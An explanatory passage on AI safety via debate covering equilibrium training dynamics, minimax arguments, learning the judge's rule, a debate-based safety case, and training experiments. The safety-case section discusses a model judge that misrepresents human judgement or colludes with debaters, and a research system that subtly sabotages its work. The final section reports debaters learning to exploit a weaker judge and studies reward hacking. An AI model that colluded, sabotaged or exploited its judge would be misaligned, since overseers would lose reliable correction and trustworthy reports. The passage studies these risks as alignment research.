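When the goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, how a debater should change its strategy depends on its opponent. Irving and colleagues described how this could make training unstable. The debaters could learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to an opponent that happens to lie.

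The earlier table game, in which Bob cannot see whether Alice has lied, behaves this way. If she tells the truth with probability p and he challenges with probability q, her expected payoff is

4pq − p − 3q + 1.

Alice gains by being more truthful when q is above 1/4, and Bob gains by challenging more when p is below 3/4. Suppose both adjust their probabilities at the same time, each by 0.05 times the slope of their own payoff. The probabilities circle the equilibrium at p = 3/4 and q = 1/4, moving slightly further from it with every step. Starting from p = 0.70 and q = 0.25, Bob has stopped challenging after 86 steps, and Alice then begins to lie more.

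Some algorithms avoid this in a weaker sense. Lechner and colleagues cite work by Xinyi Chen and colleagues and by Buzaglo and colleagues on no-regret debaters, whose average results approach those of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. When both debaters learn this way, their average play over time converges to an equilibrium. The latest version of each debater may still be far from that equilibrium, so a developer who wanted the guarantee would have to keep many old versions and choose among them at random.

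To reach a Stackelberg equilibrium led by Alice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she learns from debates in which he plays close to his best response. In the table game, if Bob always responds perfectly, Alice's payoff is the smaller of 3p − 2 and 1 − p. This rises until p reaches 3/4 and then falls, so small steps take her to the right policy and keep her near it. Bob never settles, because he switches between always and never challenging as she crosses 3/4. His instability matters if users rely on him to point out flaws after training.

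### When the order of commitment matters

The soundness theorem of prover-estimator debate provides a good Bob for each Alice, which limits what she can earn if she commits first. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 can sometimes turn such a guarantee into a stronger one. In a zero-sum game where each player has finitely many strategies and may mix them,

max_A min_B V(A, B) = min_B max_A V(A, B).

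The left side is the most Alice can secure if she commits first, and the right side is the lowest value Bob can hold her to if he commits first. So if Bob can answer each of Alice's mixed strategies with one that holds her to s, then he also has a single mixed strategy that holds her to s whatever she plays. The Stackelberg and Nash guarantees are then the same.

The prover-estimator game is zero-sum and has finite strategy sets, so the minimax theorem applies. But the argument also needs the soundness theorem's bound to hold for mixtures of Alice's strategies, and the theorem covers only definite ones. A bound that holds for definite strategies may not hold for mixtures. In the table game, Bob can hold Alice to 0 or less against either definite choice, but if she tells the truth three times out of four, she gets 1/4 on average whatever he does.

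Even with a bound for mixtures, the single Bob might be enormous, because he may have to choose among very many circuits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the logarithm of the number of possible Alices is about as large as the number of weights in her network. If her network has a billion 16-bit weights and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, a standard sampling argument shows that about 2 × 10¹⁴ circuits are enough to come within 0.01 of the best mixture, though nobody has shown that Bob needs so many. Training would also have to produce the mixture, and averaging the weights of two networks doesn't mix their strategies.

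The minimax theorem doesn't apply if the game is not zero-sum, for instance because Alice has a second objective or the judge is also a player. When it does apply, it gives Bob a single mixed strategy that is safe against every Alice. That strategy need not be dominant, because another may do better against a weak Alice. In sensitivity and doubly-efficient debate, Bob already has one strategy for all opponents, so these protocols' guarantees don't need the theorem.

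### Debaters who must learn what the judge accepts

The equilibrium arguments assume that the payoffs are given and that the debaters can predict the judge. Lechner and colleagues instead study debaters who must learn the judge's rule from verdicts alone. In each round, the debaters receive a question, Alice proposes an answer, both argue, and they see the verdict. The debaters know a set of possible judges that includes the real one. Lechner and colleagues measure success by how often Alice proposes a wrong answer.

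In one example, every round has the same yes-or-no question, and Alice has two possible arguments. If she uses the sound one, the judge gives the right answer whatever Bob says. If she uses the other, the judge adopts whichever answer Bob supports. Alice starts with a random answer and argument, keeps the pair as long as it wins, and tries another when it loses.

If Bob always contradicts her, only the right answer with the sound argument can win, and she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. If Bob always agrees with her, then a quarter of the time she starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument and wins every round, so she makes at least T/4 mistakes on average over T rounds.

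The Bob who agrees is optimal if we judge him by how many debates he loses in the worst case. A perfect Alice wins every debate whatever Bob says, so all his strategies have the same worst case. Lechner and colleagues propose measuring Bob's regret instead, which excludes rounds that no Bob could have won. They prove that Alice's mistakes never exceed the sum of the two debaters' regrets. The flaw is in the worst-case measure and not necessarily in rewarding wins, because a Bob trained to win against this Alice would learn to contradict her.

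In a second example, opposed debaters who both minimize their worst-case regret can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that training debaters to cooperate deserves more attention. But the example doesn't show that opposition always fails. On most of its questions, Alice can do no better than lose half her debates, so guessing forever on the one question whose answer she could learn doesn't raise her worst-case regret. With an equally optimal strategy, she would learn that answer and also make at most one mistake. Cooperation also requires both debaters to want the right answer, which debate was meant not to assume.

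The same framework shows how wrong verdicts slow learning. Suppose the right answer is the same for all questions, and on each question one of the four possible pairs of arguments misleads the judge. With no other errors, cooperating debaters can keep their expected mistakes below nine, however long they play. Now suppose that in a third of the first 300 rounds, chosen at random, the verdict is wrong whatever the debaters say. In the other rounds, the debaters cannot tell which pair misleads the judge, so the verdict is right three times out of four. Overall, the verdict is right 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of the time, so it is as uninformative as a coin toss. About 100 unavoidable wrong verdicts therefore lead to about 150 mistakes in total over those 300 rounds.

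If debaters can learn a set of judges with d mistakes when no verdict is wrong, a randomized method from Lechner and colleagues makes at most 16kd mistakes on average when k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the label after each round, the number of mistakes grows roughly as k plus smaller terms, so the learner's error rate approaches the rate of wrong labels. In debate, the error rate may stay several times higher than the rate of wrong verdicts.

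### From a theorem to a safety case

In the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the AI research system runs as two copies. One answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. The other works in a data centre with no outside connection for, say, 12 hours, does research that would take humans one or two weeks, and returns something like a paper. The argument has four main claims.

| Claim | Proposed evidence | Main gap |
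|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium | a proof that efficient debaters exist, flattening rewards, exploration guarantees | nobody knows how to obtain exploration guarantees |
| In such an equilibrium, at most a fraction ε′ of answers are wrong | a proof about the protocol, trial debates on checkable questions | systematic human error, unstable arguments |
| The error rate stays below a slightly higher limit ε during use | training continues on the system's real work | depends on frequent enough updates |
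| A system with error rate ε cannot cause unacceptable harm | an analysis of how many bad actions serious harm would take | abilities that grow during use, subtle sabotage |

Theorems about debate address only part of the first two claims. A theorem can show that efficient debaters exist, but not that training has found them or that human judgement leads to true answers.

Flattening rewards are evidence that training has reached a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help. A debater might still have a much better strategy that it never tries. If Bob never raises a certain objection, training cannot reward him for it, and the rewards level off just as they would at a global equilibrium. As weak evidence that training could find a global equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues point out that algorithms can quickly solve Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table. Debate is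 far too large to write out this way, and turning what a network has learned from examples into step-by-step arguments might require very large trees.

One proposed test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If her reward drops sharply, the debaters were not in equilibrium. Because the game is zero-sum, the drop is a lower bound on what Bob could have gained, and therefore on α. A small drop is weaker evidence that they were in equilibrium, since Bob may again avoid the objection that would have won. Other ideas include training a model to predict how much exploration would increase reward, or drawing many samples from a trusted model to estimate what reward the debaters should be able to reach.

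Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging whether prover-estimator training has worked by Alice's average payoff, which should fall below a known threshold if she lacks good arguments. But her payoff also depends on Bob. If he has learned nothing, she may earn a high payoff for wrong answers, so a developer needs to run the test with a frozen Alice before interpreting her payoff.

A model would usually stand in for the human judge, and Buhl and colleagues worry that a capable one might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. They also note that prover-estimator debate lacks the protection that cross-examination gives against shifting definitions, so a false argument could survive even if people judged every leaf correctly.

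For the last claim, Buhl and colleagues compare the expected number of bad actions with the number needed to sabotage the research. Suppose a run involves 1,000 actions, one in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But a bound on the average error rate does not make errors independent. A system that behaved perfectly in 999 runs and badly throughout the thousandth would have the same average. Buhl and colleagues do not give this example, but they acknowledge that errors might be coordinated. As a separate check, they propose that developers use each finished research paper only if it passes every one of several debates. They conclude that current techniques do not support a strong argument of this kind.

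### What training experiments have found

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested whether language models can learn prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, which has multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Alice argued that a given answer was right, broke her claim into subclaims and chose one to pursue, while Bob gave each subclaim a probability. Both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model of about a billion weights. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human judge, deciding by majority vote over several checks.

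Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. Bob's weights changed in every iteration and Alice's in every fifth, in line with the recommendation that Bob learn faster. Alice trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Bob trained to minimize his Brier score, the squared difference between his probability and the truth (1 or 0).

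Neither debater clearly improved. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% and his Brier score fluctuated throughout. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her policy hardly moved from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion weights did no better, although the larger one took four days to train for 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-weight model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

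Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theorem do not automatically produce an equilibrium that gradient-based training can find, and they attribute the failure more to the structure of the problem than to scale. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Alice received at most 20 updates in the 100-iteration run, so it is unsurprising that her policy barely changed. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and Alice often failed to produce the coherent decompositions that completeness requires.

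Bob's training also differed from the protocol. In the theorem, his reward is the negative of Alice's, and the judge answers only the last subclaim. In the experiment, he learned from the correct answers to subclaims throughout the debate, so the game was no longer zero-sum. The experiment did not test obfuscated arguments, but its results show that small models can fail before such arguments arise. Guan and Hou recommend first making the judge's answers reliable, then training Bob alone until his probabilities are accurate, and finally training Alice and Bob together.

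Other training experiments have been more encouraging, though they use simpler protocols. Carro and colleagues report that self-play training improved judges' accuracy in a 2024 study by Arnesen and colleagues. In 2026, Wells and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Li and colleagues mention a large mathematics training effort by Shao and colleagues (2025), in which one model criticized a proof and another criticized the criticism.

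*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains debaters on the verdicts of a fixed, weaker judge, without using correct answers as rewards. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task well. Carro and colleagues describe the results as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary RLAIF, but they still regard exploitation of the judge as an open problem. The equilibrium argument gives a reason to expect this exploitation. If a false statement reliably wins before a particular judge, the debaters' best responses will include it, and training closer to equilibrium will make it more common.
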